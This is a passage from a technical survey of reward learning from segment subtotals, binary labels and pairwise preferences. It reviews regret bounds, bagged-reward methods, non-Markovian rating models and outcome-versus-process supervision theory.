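With one label per episode, the two policies score 10 and 9, and both get a "yes" more than 99.98 per cent of the time. With five labels per episode, each segment scores 2 under the first policy and 1.8 under the second, and the chances of a "yes" are 88.1 and 85.8 per cent. That gap is still small, but we can detect it with a few hundred episodes.

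### Why more subtotals barely reduce regret

For sum feedback with known transitions, Du and colleagues prove that their algorithm E-LinUCB has regret at most of order

$$SA\sqrt{HK},$$

up to a logarithmic factor, plus terms that don't grow with $K$. They also prove that no algorithm can do better than order $\sqrt{SAHK}$ in the worst case. Neither expression contains $m$, which appears only inside a logarithm in the full upper bound. The two bounds differ by a factor of $\sqrt{SA}$, but agree on the dependence on $H$ and $m$. With unknown transitions, the upper bound is of order $S^{5/2}A^2H\sqrt K$, again without $m$.

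To see why, suppose that every step of an episode has the same unknown reward. A segment's sum then contains this reward $H/m$ times, with noise of variance $H/m$. The information in one measurement is the square of the multiplier divided by the variance, so an episode with $m$ segments provides

$$m \cdot \frac{(H/m)^2}{H/m} = H.$$

More segments mean more measurements, but each contains less of the reward, and the two effects cancel exactly. In a varied episode, the subtotals show which part earned more, but regret depends only on the totals of whole episodes, and adding up the subtotals gives the same total with the same noise.

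This result holds only if the noise is independent at each step. When losses are adversarial, hiding the individual losses from the learner can multiply the regret by $H$, as Lancewicki and Mansour's lower bound shows.

The cancellation also depends on noise that grows with the length of the segment. A person's rating might instead have the same error, of variance $\sigma^2$, whether it covers a minute or an hour. The information in the example is then

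$$m \cdot \frac{(H/m)^2}{\sigma^2} = \frac{H^2}{m\sigma^2},$$

which falls as $m$ rises. One rating of the whole episode would then be better than ten ratings of its parts, at least for measuring the total. Real evaluators are probably somewhere between these cases, since a long drive is harder to rate accurately than a short one, but not a hundred times harder.

E-LinUCB begins with exploratory episodes chosen to measure the worst-measured combination of step rewards as well as possible. This improves on the original bound of Efroni and colleagues by a factor of $\sqrt H$ when $m = 1$. But the algorithm is slow to compute, and Du and colleagues designed it mainly to determine the role of $m$.

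### Why more labels can help enormously

For binary feedback with known transitions, Du and colleagues propose an algorithm called SegBiTS. It estimates the step rewards by logistic regression on the visit counts of each segment, adds random noise as in Thompson sampling, and plans with the result. Its regret grows like $\sqrt K$ up to logarithmic factors, with a constant that contains the factor

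$$\exp\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where step rewards lie between $-r_{\max}$ and $r_{\max}$. A version for unknown transitions has the same factor. If $H = 100$ and $r_{\max} = 0.5$, this factor is about 70 billion for one segment, 148 for five and 3.5 for twenty.

A better algorithm couldn't avoid this. Du and colleagues prove that for any constant $c$ between 0 and ½, the worst-case regret of every algorithm is at least of order

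$$\exp\left(\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - c\right)\frac{H r_{\max}}{m}\right)\sqrt{SAmK}$$

once $K$ is large enough. In their hard case, the agent's first action leads either to a state that always gives the maximum reward or to one that always gives slightly less. Both kinds of episode have very high totals, so nearly every label is a "yes", as in the first column of the table.

These factors don't predict how much reward a learner will lose. With 9 states, 5 actions and one segment, for example, the lower bound applies only after more than $10^{21}$ episodes. Because of the factor $\sqrt m$, the lower bound also eventually rises again as segments get shorter. The table shows the same effect, with ten labels per episode doing slightly worse than five. Very short segments have scores near zero, so their labels are close to coin tosses.

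The damage also depends on where the totals lie relative to the threshold. If one policy has a total of +5 and another −5, a single label separates them almost perfectly. An evaluator could keep labels informative by raising the standard as the agent improves, so that about half the episodes still get a "yes". Du and colleagues' model doesn't cover this, because its threshold is fixed at zero. Asking which of two segments is better can similarly keep labels informative, since the answer depends only on the difference between their totals.

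### The experiments of Du and colleagues

Du and colleagues tested their algorithms on simulated tasks with 100 steps, $r_{\max} = 0.5$ and between 1 and 100 segments, and averaged the regret over 20 runs. The tests with labels used 9 states and 30,000 episodes. The tests with sums used only 3 states and 1,000 episodes, because those algorithms are slow.

The results matched the theorems. Under sum feedback, regret stayed almost constant when there were few segments and fell slightly when there were many. Under binary feedback, regret fell rapidly as the number of segments rose.

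The results for labels probably understate how informative a single label is. In the test task, the best action usually leads to a state with a reward of +0.5, and any other action usually leads to one with −0.5. A policy that always takes the best action should therefore get a "yes" nearly every time, and one that never does should nearly always get a "no". But SegBiTS sets its exploration noise for the worst case. With one segment, its formula assumes labels are so uninformative that the noise hardly falls over 30,000 episodes. Much of the regret may come from this worst-case setting rather than from a lack of information in the labels.

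### What subtotals reveal about individual steps

Subtotals help much more with learning accurate step rewards than with achieving low regret. After the first two trajectories, the possible rewards for the robot on dirt and grass formed a line. Suppose the evaluator also reports a subtotal of −2 for the first two steps of trajectory 1, both on dirt. This gives −1 for dirt, and the two totals then give −3 for grass and 10 for the target, so the robot no longer needs the missing trajectory to determine the rewards.

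Subtotals also limit potential shaping. Without discounting, shaping changes a segment's sum by the potential of its last state minus that of its first. The subtotals therefore stay the same only if these two potentials are equal for every possible segment. If a boundary can fall at any state, the potential must be the same everywhere, so shaping can't change the rewards.

Du and colleagues' result for sum feedback does not account for this benefit. E-LinUCB assumes that some mixture of policies produces segments varied enough to identify every step reward. Whole-episode totals often don't meet this condition, and subtotals never make it harder to meet, since every total is a sum of subtotals. For someone who wants to know what the evaluator values, a few subtotals may well be worth the extra effort even if they hardly reduce regret.

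### Bags of steps

Tang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward*, studied segment feedback before Du and colleagues, using neural networks rather than proving regret bounds. They call a group of consecutive steps with one reward a bag. Their method divides each bag's reward among its steps using a transformer, a type of neural network also used in language models. The transformer's attention is bidirectional, so the estimate for each step can draw on all the other steps in the bag, including later ones.

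Later steps can matter for dividing a reward. For example, it may not be clear whether a robot reached for a cup correctly until it closes its hand two steps later. RUDDER's network reads forward only, so it would assign the reward to the step at which the outcome became predictable. A bidirectional network also reads later steps, but it can give the same state and action different rewards in different bags. Its redistributed reward therefore isn't Markov, and the agent has to average over these differences.

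Tang and colleagues report that their method consistently outperforms existing approaches. The choice of method should matter less as bags get shorter, because a method can only misplace reward within a bag. In a 1,000-step episode, a reward can end up at most 24 steps from where it belongs if each bag has 25 steps, but up to 999 steps away if there is a single total for the whole episode. If each bag has only one step, the feedback already gives the reward for every step.

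*EBaReT* (2025) applies bagged rewards to automated bidding for online advertising, where conversions are sporadic. It divides a bag's total in proportion to positive weights:

$$\hat r_t = \frac{e^{d(s_t,a_t)/\beta}}{\sum_{j \in B_t} e^{d(s_j,a_j)/\beta}} \sum_{j \in B_t} r_j.$$

$B_t$ is the bag that contains step $t$. The score $d(s_t,a_t)$ comes from a discriminator, a network trained to tell two kinds of data apart, and the training data include both expert and non-expert bidding. The parameter $\beta$ controls how uneven the shares are, and a very large $\beta$ would make them nearly equal. With $\beta = 0.4$ and a total of 10, steps with scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 get about 6.7, 2.4 and 0.9.

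The shares add up exactly to the bag's total, which least squares doesn't guarantee. But every share has the same sign as the total, so a harmful step in a successful bag still gets a positive reward. In the robot example, this formula can't give dirt a negative reward and the target a positive one in the same bag.

### A weekly survey and twelve decisions

In digital health, an app may make many decisions before it receives a single outcome. *Harnessing Causality in Reinforcement Learning with Bagged Decision Times* (Gao, Lai and colleagues, 2025) considers an app whose activity suggestions over a day share one reward. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) extends the period to a week. In a planned trial called ADAPT, about 75 cardiac rehabilitation patients will use the second paper's system for 36 weeks. Twice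 a day from Monday to Saturday, the system decides whether to send an activity suggestion. The week's 12 decisions share one reward, based on a survey of how the patient feels about being active rather than on how active the patient was.

Patients sometimes skip the survey or get a shorter one, so the system estimates the weekly score from the available answers and other data. It also adds a potential shaping term based on how useful the patient seems to find the app. This term is meant to account for the harm of annoying patients with suggestions before the annoyance affects how they feel about exercise.

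To divide the resulting reward $R_w$ for the decisions of week $w$, the system describes the $i$-th of the 12 decisions by a list of features $x_{w,i}$. The features include the patient's recent state and what happened after the decision, such as the estimated effect of a suggestion on the step count over the next four hours. The system then fits the coefficients $b$ to all completed weeks:

$$\hat b = \arg\min_b \frac{1}{\sigma^2} \sum_{w} \left( R_w - \sum_{i=1}^{12} x_{w,i}^\top b \right)^2 + (b - b_0)^\top \Sigma_0^{-1} (b - b_0).$$

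Here $\sigma^2$ and $\Sigma_0$ set how strongly each term counts, and each decision gets the reward $x_{w,i}^\top \hat b$. The first term is the same squared error on totals as in least-squares regression. The second pulls the coefficients toward values $b_0$ from an earlier trial instead of toward zero, which matters because each patient provides at most one total a week to estimate about twenty coefficients. The 12 rewards only approximately add up to the weekly reward, because the method has no final correction like the one in RUDDER.

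All the evidence so far comes from simulation. Liu, Cho and colleagues built a simulator from the records of 28 participants in the earlier trial. They used it to run 200 trials of 75 patients in each of three environments, where the suggestions had weak, medium or strong effects. The standard learning algorithm did no better than sending suggestions at random half the time, and adding the shaping term alone didn't help. Only the version with both shaping and reward redistribution beat random sending. Its advantage was small in the weak and medium environments and clear in the strong one. It learned to send more suggestions in the morning.

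Liu, Cho and colleagues didn't test redistribution without shaping, so it's unclear whether the method needs both. The simulator follows the same expert-drawn diagram of causes and effects that guided the choice of features, which probably favours the redistribution method. In real patients, the suggestions may work in ways the diagram leaves out. The planned trial alone won't show whether redistribution helps, because the researchers chose the version with both shaping and redistribution for all patients who use the learning system.

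## When a judgement of the whole is not the sum of its steps

Dividing a weekly survey score among twelve decisions assumes that each decision adds a separate amount to the score. But one badly timed suggestion might spoil a patient's whole week, however good the other eleven were. People also tend to judge an experience by its most intense moment and its end, a pattern psychologists call the peak-end rule. *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (Early, Bewley and colleagues, 2022) gives three examples of ratings that depend on history. A gymnastics judge expects the parts of a routine in a certain order. The owner of a household robot rates it partly by mood, which depends on what happened earlier in the day. A traveller's star rating for a holiday may reflect a few memorable moments.

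### An evaluator who scores only the worst moment

Suppose a passenger rates a drive with two intersections. Careful handling of an intersection deserves a 10 and careless handling a 2, and the passenger gives the whole drive the lower of its two intersection scores.

| First intersection | Second intersection | Rating | Best fit with step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 10 | 8 |
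| Careful | Careless | 2 | 4 |
| Careless | Careful | 2 | 4 |
| Careless | Careless | 2 | 0 |

No Markov step reward adds up to these ratings. The first and last drives together contain one careful and one careless handling of each intersection, and so do the two middle drives. Any step rewards would therefore give both pairs the same total, but the ratings add up to 12 for one pair and 4 for the other. The mismatch remains even if each intersection has its own rewards, as long as the state at the second intersection doesn't include what happened at the first.

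If all four drives are equally common, least squares gives the values in the last column, where careful handling is worth 4 points at each intersection. But care at only one intersection adds nothing, and care at both adds 8. An agent with enough time to be careful only once would waste that time. Collecting more drives doesn't help, although the persistent errors show that the assumption that the steps add up is wrong.

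The problem disappears if the learner keeps track of the worst score so far. The reward for the first intersection is then its own score, and the reward for the second is the change in the worst score. A careful intersection followed by a careless one gives rewards of 10 and −8, while the reverse order gives 2 and 0. These rewards depend on history, but they become Markov once the state includes the worst score so far.

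### Learning a hidden state from ratings

In that example we knew what the evaluator remembers. Early and colleagues try to learn it from the ratings. They write the total as

$$G(\tau) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} R(s_t, a_t, h_{t+1}), \qquad h_{t+1} = \delta(h_t, s_t, a_t),$$

where $h$ is a hidden state that carries information forward and $\delta$ is the rule that updates it. The learner sees only trajectories and their totals. It has to find $R$, $\delta$ and the initial hidden state that minimize the squared error on the totals. The hidden state can represent the evaluator's mood or a feature of the environment that only the evaluator notices, and the mathematics is the same for both. It can't affect what happens next in the environment, so the evaluator has to be a spectator.

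This is an instance of multiple instance learning, in which a learner gets labels for bags of items rather than for single items. Here the trajectory is the bag and its steps are the items. Early and colleagues compared four neural networks:

- **Independent steps.** The network predicts a reward from each state and action separately and adds the rewards up. This is the sum assumption.
- **Whole-trajectory LSTM.** An LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that RUDDER uses, reads the trajectory and predicts the total from its final memory. The reward for a step is the change in the predicted total, as in RUDDER, but training corrects only the final prediction.
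- **Step-reward LSTM.** The LSTM outputs a reward at every step and adds them up, so that training acts on the step rewards directly.
- **Step-reward LSTM with a skip connection.** The output layer also receives the features of the current state and action directly, so the memory only needs to store history.

In four of the five test tasks, the agent moves around a square for 100 steps, and the networks' only inputs are its position and action. In Timer, the reward for being in a treasure zone is −1 per step for the first 50 steps and +1 per step after that. In Key, the treasure zone gives a reward only if the agent has already picked up a key in another zone. In Charger, the treasure zone gives more reward the longer the agent has spent in a charging zone. In Moving, the treasure zone moves from side to side. The fifth task is a version of Lunar Lander in which the spacecraft has to stay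 on the pad for 50 steps, then take off and hover.

The table gives the mean squared error for three of the tasks, averaged over ten runs.

| Network | Timer, total | Timer, step | Key, total | Key, step | Charger, total | Charger, step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent steps | 130.8 | 0.217 | 7.76 | 0.011 | 7.78 | 0.025 |
| Whole-trajectory LSTM | 3.2 | 101.8 | 0.36 | 0.010 | 0.69 | 0.037 |
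| Step-reward LSTM | 7.3 | 0.263 | 0.49 | 0.002 | 0.63 | 0.005 |
| Step-reward LSTM with skip connection | 0.6 | 0.073 | 0.39 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.001 |

The network that treats steps independently predicts totals badly because the same position can have different rewards at different times. The last network is the best overall at predicting both totals and step rewards.

Early and colleagues then trained agents on the learned rewards and gave each agent the network's hidden state, because an agent that sees only its position can't tell whether it has the key. Agents with the true rewards but no hidden state did poorly. Agents trained with the skip-connection network came closest to those that had both the true rewards and the true hidden state, and outperformed them in Timer and Lunar Lander. Of the three LSTM versions, only this one produced agents that reliably learned to hover in Lunar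 Lander. Early and colleagues suggest that the learned hidden states may be easier to learn from than the true ones.

Early and colleagues made learning easier by limiting the hidden state to two numbers, which they knew were enough to store the relevant history in every task. They also used a formula instead of human evaluators to produce all the ratings. They did test noisy ratings by swapping the labels of some trajectories. On nearly every measure, they had to swap at least 30 per cent of the labels before the best network did as badly as the independent-steps network did without noise. This result is encouraging, but human errors are unlikely to be random swaps.

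If a model learns something like the peak-end rule, it isn't obvious how an agent should use it. A holiday planner that maximizes predicted star ratings might spend most of the budget on one spectacular day and a good last evening, when the traveller might have had a better time over two evenly pleasant weeks. Early and colleagues leave open whether agents should maximize the biased rating or correct for the bias, but argue that the model has to include the bias in either case. That seems right, since nobody can correct for a bias without modelling it.

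### Giving some steps more weight

Another way to relax the sum assumption is to let some steps count more than others. Tang, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Simple Sum of Delayed Rewards*, model the feedback on a segment as

$$\hat R(\tau) = \sum_{t \in \tau} w_t(\tau)\, \hat r_t(\tau_{0:t}).$$

The reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on the steps up to and including $t$, while the weight $w_t$ can depend on the whole segment. A transformer computes both. The weights always average 1 over the segment, so equal weights give the plain sum.

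This model can reproduce the passenger's ratings exactly, with a reward of 5 for a careful intersection and 1 for a careless one. If the driver handles both intersections the same way, each has a weight of 1, so the total is 10 when both are careful and 2 when both are careless. If one is careful and the other careless, the careless one has a weight of 2 and the careful one a weight of 0, so the total is 2.

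Tang and colleagues tested the model on five simulated control tasks with episodes of 1,000 steps. The learner got one reward for every 5 to 500 steps, which the experimenters computed from the hidden step rewards $r_t$ in three ways:

| Name | Reward for a segment of $n$ steps |
|---|---|
| SumSquare | $\sum_t \lvert r_t \rvert\, r_t$ |
| SquareSum | $\left\lvert \sum_t r_t \right\rvert \sum_t r_t$ |
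| Max | $\sum_t w_t r_t$, where $w_t = n\, e^{3 r_t} / \sum_j e^{3 r_j}$ |

Tang and colleagues report that their new method beat uniform redistribution, RRD and their own earlier method for bagged rewards in most of these tests, with three random seeds each. The new method's lead was clearest in SumSquare. In SquareSum, its performance fell somewhat as the segments got longer.

The SumSquare results are weaker evidence than they look, because SumSquare doesn't violate the sum assumption. Since $\lvert r_t \rvert\, r_t$ depends only on the current state and action, it is a Markov step reward, and the feedback is its sum. The other methods must have fallen behind for a different reason. RRD, for example, is biased towards evenly spread rewards, and squaring makes large rewards stand out more. The Max formula also closely resembles the model's own formula, as both use weights that average 1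 and come from the same kind of exponential function, so SquareSum is probably the fairest of the three tests.

When the feedback was a plain sum, the method performed about as well as the best alternatives despite its extra flexibility, and in a task with a four-legged robot the learned weights stayed close to 1. With Max feedback, the weights peaked at the steps with the highest hidden rewards. The model can evidently learn several rules for combining rewards, but these experiments can't show which rule people use.

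### Comparing segments by their sums

Many evaluators find it easier to choose the better of two clips than to score one. The usual model of such choices is the Bradley-Terry model. It applies the earlier formula for error-prone comparisons, with $\beta = 1$, to two segments $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\sum_{\sigma_1} r - \sum_{\sigma_2} r\right]\right)},$$

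where $\succ$ means "is preferred to" and the sums run over the steps of each segment. If the first sum is higher by 4, for example, the person chooses the first segment with a probability of 98 per cent. The learner looks for the reward function that makes the observed choices most likely.

The sum of rewards over a segment is called its partial return. Using partial return to explain people's choices between segments makes the sum assumption again. It also ignores where each segment leaves the agent, which matters because a segment usually stops before the episode does. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* with two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one, the car speeds toward the wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a likely crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because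 only the second includes a penalty, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

### Comparing segments by their regret

Knox and colleagues propose that people judge a segment by how far its actions fall short of the best ones. They call this shortfall regret. It concerns the actions in one segment, unlike a learner's regret over many episodes. With $V^*$ and $Q^*$ for the state and action values under the best policy, it is

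$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t} \left[ V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t) \right].$$

The regret preference model puts this into the same logistic formula, with the lower regret preferred:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\left(-\left[\mathrm{regret}(\sigma_2) - \mathrm{regret}(\sigma_1)\right]\right)}.$$

If nothing is random, the values of the intermediate states cancel, and the regret is the value of the first state minus both the partial return and the value of the last state.

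Suppose the robot on dirt and grass is five dirt steps from the target. Each dirt step has a reward of −1 and the target has a reward of +10, so the robot's position is worth 5.

| Segment | Partial return | Value of the last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dirt steps toward the target | −2 | 7 | 0 |
| Two dirt steps away from it | −2 | 3 | 4 |

The two segments have equal partial returns, so the Bradley-Terry model on sums predicts that each will be chosen half the time. The regret model predicts that 98 per cent of choices will favour the first segment.

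The models also treat luck differently. Say a lottery ticket costs 1 and has a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 0.9 on average, so the purchase has a regret of 0.9 even if the ticket wins. The partial return of the winning segment, however, is 99. A person might judge either the decision or the outcome. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds a third model based on the change in expected return, which is the partial return plus the value of the last state minus the value of the first. This model counts luck, and it agrees with the regret model when nothing is random.

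### What people preferred in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested the two main models on people recruited online. The participants first learned a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and every move cost 1 or 2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Each participant then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, Knox and colleagues had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

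They measured how well each model predicted preferences it hadn't been fitted to, using cross-entropy loss (lower is better). Guessing scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. When the difference in partial return was the same, participants still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, so they considered more than the sum. But neither model predicts individual choices well. The regret model typically assigned the observed choice a probability of 57 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for partial return. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because participants could also answer that two segments were equally good.

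Small differences in prediction can still affect the policies. Knox and colleagues split the preferences into groups, learned a reward function from each group and computed the best policy for it. With about 180 or more preferences per group, both models always led to near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With between 18 and 91 preferences per group, the regret model reached near-optimal performance more often. If anything, the test favoured the partial return model, because the researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to help it. Without that batch, its policies were worse than random movement.

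They also ran a test without people on 100 randomly generated delivery grids. Each model learned from preferences that fit its own assumptions perfectly, and the regret model again did better at every dataset size. The regret model thus describes people somewhat better, and it also leads to better policies even when each model is right about the evaluator.

All of this evidence comes from one simple game with no randomness, where participants had learned the rules and rewards beforehand. It is good evidence that people consider where a segment leads, but weaker evidence for the exact regret formula, particularly for tasks where the evaluator doesn't know the best action.

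### What each kind of comparison can identify

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited regret-based preferences always identify the set of optimal policies, even if the person never makes a mistake. A segment has zero regret if all its actions are optimal and positive regret otherwise. The person therefore ranks the zero-regret segments first, and the actions in them are the optimal actions.

Comparisons of partial returns don't offer this guarantee. Even an error-free ordering may not determine whether a gamble is worth taking, for the reason given earlier for whole trajectories. And even with noisy choices, comparing equally long segments can't reveal a constant added to every step reward, because it raises both sums by the same amount. Such a constant can change the best policy when an episode can end early. If we add 2 to every step reward in the robot example, dirt goes from −1 to +1,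 and the robot does best by never reaching the target. Totals of whole episodes would reveal this mistake, because episodes differ in length.

Knox and colleagues found that without a workaround for this problem, the partial return model performed very badly in grid tasks that can end early. Many earlier experiments avoided the problem by giving all episodes the same length. A third failure is that nobody can infer the discount factor from single-step segments, because they contain no later rewards.

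However, the regret model has its own identification problem if we want the reward function and not just a policy. Potential shaping lowers $V^*(s)$ and $Q^*(s,a)$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so it leaves every regret unchanged. If people choose by regret, their choices therefore can't be used to distinguish a reward function from a shaped version of it. Comparisons of single steps would determine every step reward up to one common constant if people instead chose by partial return with the usual errors.

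The regret model's guarantee also covers only the environment in which people made the comparisons. Regret depends only on action values, and Skalse and colleagues proved that such feedback can leave an action's reward undetermined once the action's transition probabilities change. An agent using a reward function learned this way may choose the right actions on the original grid but the wrong ones on another.

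The regret model is also harder to fit, because each candidate reward function has its own best policy, and the learner needs that policy's values to compute regret. Knox and colleagues approximate these values from a set of policies prepared in advance. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe a later method, contrastive preference learning, that avoids the problem by learning a policy directly from the preferences, so it returns no separate reward function.

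### When the evaluator is wrong about the environment

A person can compute regret correctly only if they know how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that it is often unrealistic to assume this knowledge, since one reason for building AI systems is to make decisions that people can't make well. In their example, a robot on a grid should reach a treasure quickly. A person wrongly believes that a robot leaving the grid on the left reappears on the right, next to the treasure, so they prefer a step to the left. A learner that knows the real grid and assumes the person chooses by regret will infer that there is a large reward on the left.

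Marklund and Van Roy instead assume that people choose by the bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T),$$

where $V$ is the person's own estimate of what will follow, right or wrong. The learner estimates $r$ and $V$ together. In the treasure example, it can explain the preference by a high $V$ at the left edge, without inventing a reward there. It can separate the two because segments that end in the same state have the same $V$, so choices between them depend on the rewards alone.

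They prove that this works under fairly general conditions. The person's goals must follow some reward function, and the person must judge each segment by imagining how it would continue, using a picture of the future that is consistent but need not be correct. The theorem concerns trajectories that never end, where adding a constant to every reward makes no difference, so it doesn't settle the problem that Knox and colleagues found in tasks that can end early.

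Marklund and Van Roy also ask what happens if the learner assumes one model and people follow another. Here the learner has unlimited data and knows the real environment.

| People choose by | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes regret | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Correct goals | Possibly wrong | Correct goals |
| Regret | Correct only if their beliefs are | Correct only if their beliefs are | Correct only if their beliefs are |
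| Bootstrapped return | Possibly wrong | Possibly wrong | Correct goals |

The last column is the safest choice in theory. The lower left cell shows a mistake that a learner could easily make. If people prefer chess positions in which they have captured the queen, a learner that assumes partial return will attach a reward to the capture. An agent might then try to capture the queen even when this makes it less likely to win. Marklund and Van Roy note that in the 2017 experiments that popularized the partial return model, the learned rewards already reflected anticipated later rewards.

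Their evidence for the bootstrapped return comes from theory and a small simulation, not from human data. Knox and colleagues tried a similar model on their human data, using the correct optimal values instead of the person's estimates, and the regret model led to policies that were at least as good. This doesn't refute the bootstrapped return, because the participants had been trained on the game and probably had few false beliefs about it. Nobody appears to have tested the two models on people who are clearly mistaken about the environment, where the models differ most.

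### Changing the evaluators, or the question

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's preferences fit a chosen model, whereas the usual approach is to look for the model that fits people best. In one experiment, they showed participants the partial return or regret of each segment. In another, they trained participants to judge by one of the two. Both methods brought preferences close to the chosen model. In a third experiment, they changed only the wording of the question. This also helped, but the effect was significant only for some models in some settings.

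The first method isn't practical, since anyone who can display a segment's partial return already knows the reward function. Training seems more useful, but in a follow-up, people trained on one task didn't conform to one of the models when they judged another. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue was the cause. Still, the results imply that whether evaluators judge by partial return or regret depends partly on their instructions.

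Another solution is to compare whole episodes. If two episodes start in the same state, run to the end and involve no randomness, their regrets differ by exactly as much as their totals, so the two models agree. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses comparisons of full trajectories for this reason, though the learner then has to work out which of many more steps made the difference. The objection to partial returns is therefore mostly about stopping early, and it applies little to end-of-episode totals. A passenger who rates a drive by its worst moment is still a problem for both partial returns and end-of-episode totals.

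*SP3O* (2026) takes a middle position for short segments. Its preference model includes a version of the action value, so it accounts for what is likely to follow, but it requires less of the evaluator than regret does. The paper argues that a person who watches a clip can often extrapolate a little beyond it without knowing how the whole environment works.

### The price of a flexible model

A model with enough memory can fit any set of totals by storing the whole trajectory, giving every step before the last a reward of 0 and putting the entire total on the last step. We therefore cannot learn anything about the individual steps from a perfect fit by such a model.

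Early and colleagues found a less extreme version of this problem. In Timer, the whole-trajectory LSTM had an error of 3.2 on totals, compared with 130.8 for the independent-steps network, but its error on step rewards was over 400 times as large. The true step rewards in that task are −1, 0 or 1, and the LSTM's predictions were typically off by about 10. Large errors of opposite sign cancelled in the sum. Some difference from the true rewards is expected, since changes in a predicted total measure credit rather than reward, but errors this large are probably not a sensible division of credit either. Results also varied widely between runs. In Lunar Lander, the LSTM had the lowest error of all on totals and by far the highest on steps.

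Making the network output explicit step rewards prevented these extreme errors, but a better fit to the totals didn't always improve the estimated step rewards. In Lunar Lander, the skip-connection network's error on totals was less than a quarter of the independent-steps network's, while the two networks' errors on step rewards were almost the same.

Weighted sums have a similar ambiguity. Two steps with rewards of 2 and 2 and weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give a total of 4, and so do rewards of 3 and 1 with weights of 1 each. In the first case, both steps were equally good and the evaluator paid more attention to one of them, while in the second, one step was better. Because the total is the same either way, it's risky to read the learned weights as a measure of what an evaluator found important.

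With comparisons, the main drawback of a more flexible model is that it needs more data. In Marklund and Van Roy's simulation, the grid had only 25 states, yet the learner needed roughly 15,000 comparisons of short segments to bring its typical reward error down to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. They deliberately made the task hard by never comparing segments that ended in the same state. Learning was faster when all segments ended in the same state, because the person's beliefs about the future then cancel out. Choosing the comparisons well can therefore reduce how flexible the model needs to be.

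For ratings, a sensible first step is to fit a model that adds up step rewards and check how well it predicts the ratings of new episodes. If its errors stay large however much data the learner collects, as they would for the passenger who rates the worst moment, the evaluator is probably doing something other than adding, or the state leaves out something the evaluator can see. The same check can't validate the step rewards of a more flexible model, because a model can predict new totals accurately and still divide them wrongly among the steps.

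## Whether outcome feedback needs more data than step feedback

Scoring every step of a 100-step episode (process supervision) takes perhaps a hundred times as much work as scoring only the result (outcome supervision). The extra work may still be worthwhile if the learner then needs far fewer episodes. Theorems published since 2025 range from a modest difference in the number of episodes needed to an exponential one, mostly because they rest on different assumptions.

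### A fixed dataset with good coverage

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers a learner that can't collect new episodes. It has $n$ recorded episodes from one policy, each with an exact total reward between 0 and 1. The learner uses least squares to fit step rewards to the totals in half of the data, then labels the steps in the other half with the fitted rewards. Any standard algorithm for recorded step rewards can then be run on the labeled half.

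The fitted rewards may add up correctly along the recorded trajectories but not along those of a new policy. The severity of this problem depends on coverage, also called concentrability, which compares how often the same trajectories or state-action pairs occur under the new policy and in the data. Suppose an agent walks 100 steps down a corridor and picks the left or right lane at each step, and its state is its position along the corridor. In the data, each lane is picked with equal probability. A policy that always goes left follows a single trajectory, which has probability $2^{-100}$ in the data, so the ratio of trajectory probabilities is about $10^{30}$. But the data contain "left" half the time at every position, so the ratio for single state-action pairs is only 2.

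The second ratio is state-action coverage. With $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ for the probability that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, it is

$$C(\pi) = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\text{data}}(s,a)}.$$

A small $C$ means good coverage. Step feedback needs only this kind of coverage, because the learner can check the reward of each pair separately. Researchers had expected outcome feedback to need trajectory coverage, which is almost never available for long episodes.

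Jia and colleagues prove that state-action coverage is enough. Let $J(\pi)$ be the policy's expected total and $\hat J(\pi)$ the same expectation under the fitted rewards. If the true reward is one of a finite set $\mathcal{R}$ of candidates, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error is at most of order

$$\left| \hat J(\pi) - J(\pi) \right| \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{H^3\, C(\pi) \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

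The number of episodes needed for a given accuracy therefore grows in proportion to $C$, as it does with step feedback, but is larger by a factor that is a power of the horizon $H$. The basic method needs good coverage of every policy the learner might choose. A more cautious version picks the policy with the best worst case across all models that fit the data, and needs coverage of only the optimal policy.

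In the example of the robot on dirt and grass, rewards fitted to the first two totals badly overrated the long detour. This isn't a counterexample, because the detour took more steps than either recorded trajectory, so the data didn't cover its later steps at all.

### From errors on totals to errors on steps

The proof uses the Markov property to rule out the case where large step errors cancel, leaving the totals correct, but stop cancelling when a new policy combines the steps differently.

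Let $f(s,a)$ be the fitted reward minus the true one, and let $s$ be a state that appears often in the data. Once we know the agent is in $s$, what happened before is independent of what happens next, so the variance of the total error is the variance of the error accumulated before $s$ plus the variance of the error after it. If the total error is nearly always close to zero, both variances must be small. A large early error would need a matching late one to cancel it, but the rest of the episode can't depend on how the agent reached $s$.

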